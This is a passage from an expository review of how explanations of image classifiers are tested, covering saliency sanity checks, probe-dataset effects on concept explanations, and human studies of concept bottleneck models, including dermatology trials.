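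Several popular methods did badly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights or its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed. It adds that numerical similarity measures sometimes rated maps as different when they looked nearly the same.

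The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing is only a minimum requirement. A program that generated random noise from the network's weights would explain nothing, but it would pass because its picture would change every time the weights were scrambled.

Failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When a picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, any map that traces edges will outline the bird, even one from a random network.

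The same check would be useful for concept vectors. Even random filters preserve some information about colour, so a linear classifier might detect "red" in a scrambled network nearly as well as in the trained one. If so, the classifier's accuracy would not be evidence of what the network had learned. The random-word experiments on concept bottleneck models were a similar check on concept names.

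### Changing the images behind the explanation

Many concept explanations depend on a separate set of labelled images, called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal.

The first comparison used Network Dissection, which names a unit after the labelled concept it overlaps most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names with the two image collections, ADE20K and Pascal. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. A unit could respond to both concepts, but its score for the name from the other collection was usually below the method's cut-off. Concept vectors also differed. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although most of them detected their concepts well. Two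 vectors trained on different halves of the same collection would also differ somewhat, so the choice of collection may not explain the whole gap.

A third method predicted the classifier's output from the labelled concepts. It explained the same classifier's "hockey arena" output with "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" when the probe images came from ADE20K, but with "plaything" and "road" when they came from Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training images.

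They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" with "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", but all five were harder for a classifier to recognise than bathrooms. If a network can recognise a bathroom more reliably than a toilet, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the toilet. On CUB, recognition scores were 2.3% for the typical concept and 65.9% for the typical species, on a scale that adjusts for how common each label is.

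The CUB comparison exaggerates how hard the concepts are to recognise. It used a whole network trained to recognise the classes, but only a linear classifier for the concepts, added on top of a network trained for something else. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which were trained directly on the concepts, recognised them well. The result is a better argument against using these concepts to explain an ordinary network than against building a model around them.

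### How many concepts can a person use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 online workers, who marked which concepts they could see in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. Another group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction guessed | Median time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
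| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The paper concludes that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. That limit is based mostly on people's preferences, since 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Their guesses about the model were no worse with 32 concepts than with 16. More worryingly, concepts helped little more than example images and took longer to use. Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, and a bottleneck model for CUB typically has 112.

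### Believing wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies for *HIVE*, with 50 online workers in each and 950 in all. In one task, workers saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that workers had to use the explanations.

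The study tested two kinds of heat map and two prototype networks on CUB. Grad-CAM makes heat maps for an ordinary network, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The last column covers photographs the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct one picked from four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
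| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations were the least likely to make a wrong prediction look right, but people still believed over half of its mistakes. People's judgments about which image patches were similar also differed from those of both prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the network's was 0.06.

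In the study by Kim, Meister and colleagues, the explanations were a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The researchers also conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions, but the study can't establish this because nobody judged predictions without an explanation. People might have believed just as many wrong predictions without one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the study for hiding the similarity scores that prototype networks use, and for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The first criticism is fair, since a close match and a poor one contribute very different amounts to ProtoPNet's sum. But Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified the explanations after pilot studies in which people found ProtoTree's full decision process overwhelming.

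### Do concepts improve decisions?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included the comparison that HIVE lacked. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two sparrow species apart in photographs from CUB. Each person judged ten items with one of four kinds of help. The concept bottleneck model used six concepts and classified about 80% of the items correctly.

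| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the person could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement in people's accuracy came from seeing the model's label. Adding concepts raised accuracy by another two to four points, but this difference was not statistically significant in either study. People with the full explanation were only slightly more accurate than the model alone.

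The best evidence that showing people the concepts helps them comes from emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, while people who saw only the label judged 55% correctly. There was no significant difference of this kind for the sparrows.

People were also much less thorough than the simulated users in earlier experiments, who corrected every concept they were given. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. With the emails, which included vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

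Leaving those people out raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. The paper's claim that interactive concepts work better than a plain label depends on this comparison, but the people who used the controls may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the inactive people made no difference for the emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because careful looking may matter more with unfamiliar birds. Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs that showed all six concepts, so hidden legs and tails were not a problem.

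### Clinicians

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a concept bottleneck model to 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology. Each clinician diagnosed ten photographs, and the model diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Seven clinicians changed concept values, 93 times in all, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. All 12 could see the concepts and change their values, so the study can't show whether either helped.

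In a second study, Furby and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often, but the researchers found no significant gain in accuracy and reported that the extra trust was sometimes misplaced.

Larger medical studies have used other explanation systems. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations in dermatologists' own terms on 116 dermatologists. The explanations increased their confidence and their trust in the system, but they were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later study with 76 dermatologists, found that balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI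 to 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to detecting melanomas and ruling them out. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The same people worked under both conditions, so practice may account for part of this small gain.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies of concept-based explanations with clinicians. In the largest, with 46 participants across six hospitals, clinicians judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly. In another, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive concepts. The review cites this difference as evidence that the type of explanation matters for clinical use. Because the studies were small and designed differently, I would treat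 the difference as a reason to compare the two types of explanation directly.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept accuracy | Whether a concept's value matches its label | Whether the model uses the concept |
| Planted captions or known rules | Whether the explanation finds a known influence | Whether it would do so in an ordinary network |
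| Edited texts | Whether the explanation predicts a change in output | How the network produced the change |
| Deletion test | How much the output depends on what was removed | Whether the drop is due to an unfamiliar input |
| Randomisation check | Whether the explanation depends on what the network learned | Whether it describes this correctly |
| Second probe dataset | Whether the explanation depends on the choice of images | Which of two explanations is right |
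| Leakage measures | Extra information in a concept's value | Whether the predictor uses that information |
| Prototype metrics | Whether matches are stable and fall on the same part | Which property of the part matters |
| People's ratings | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
| Decisions with and without explanations | Whether explanations help people | Whether the explanations are true |
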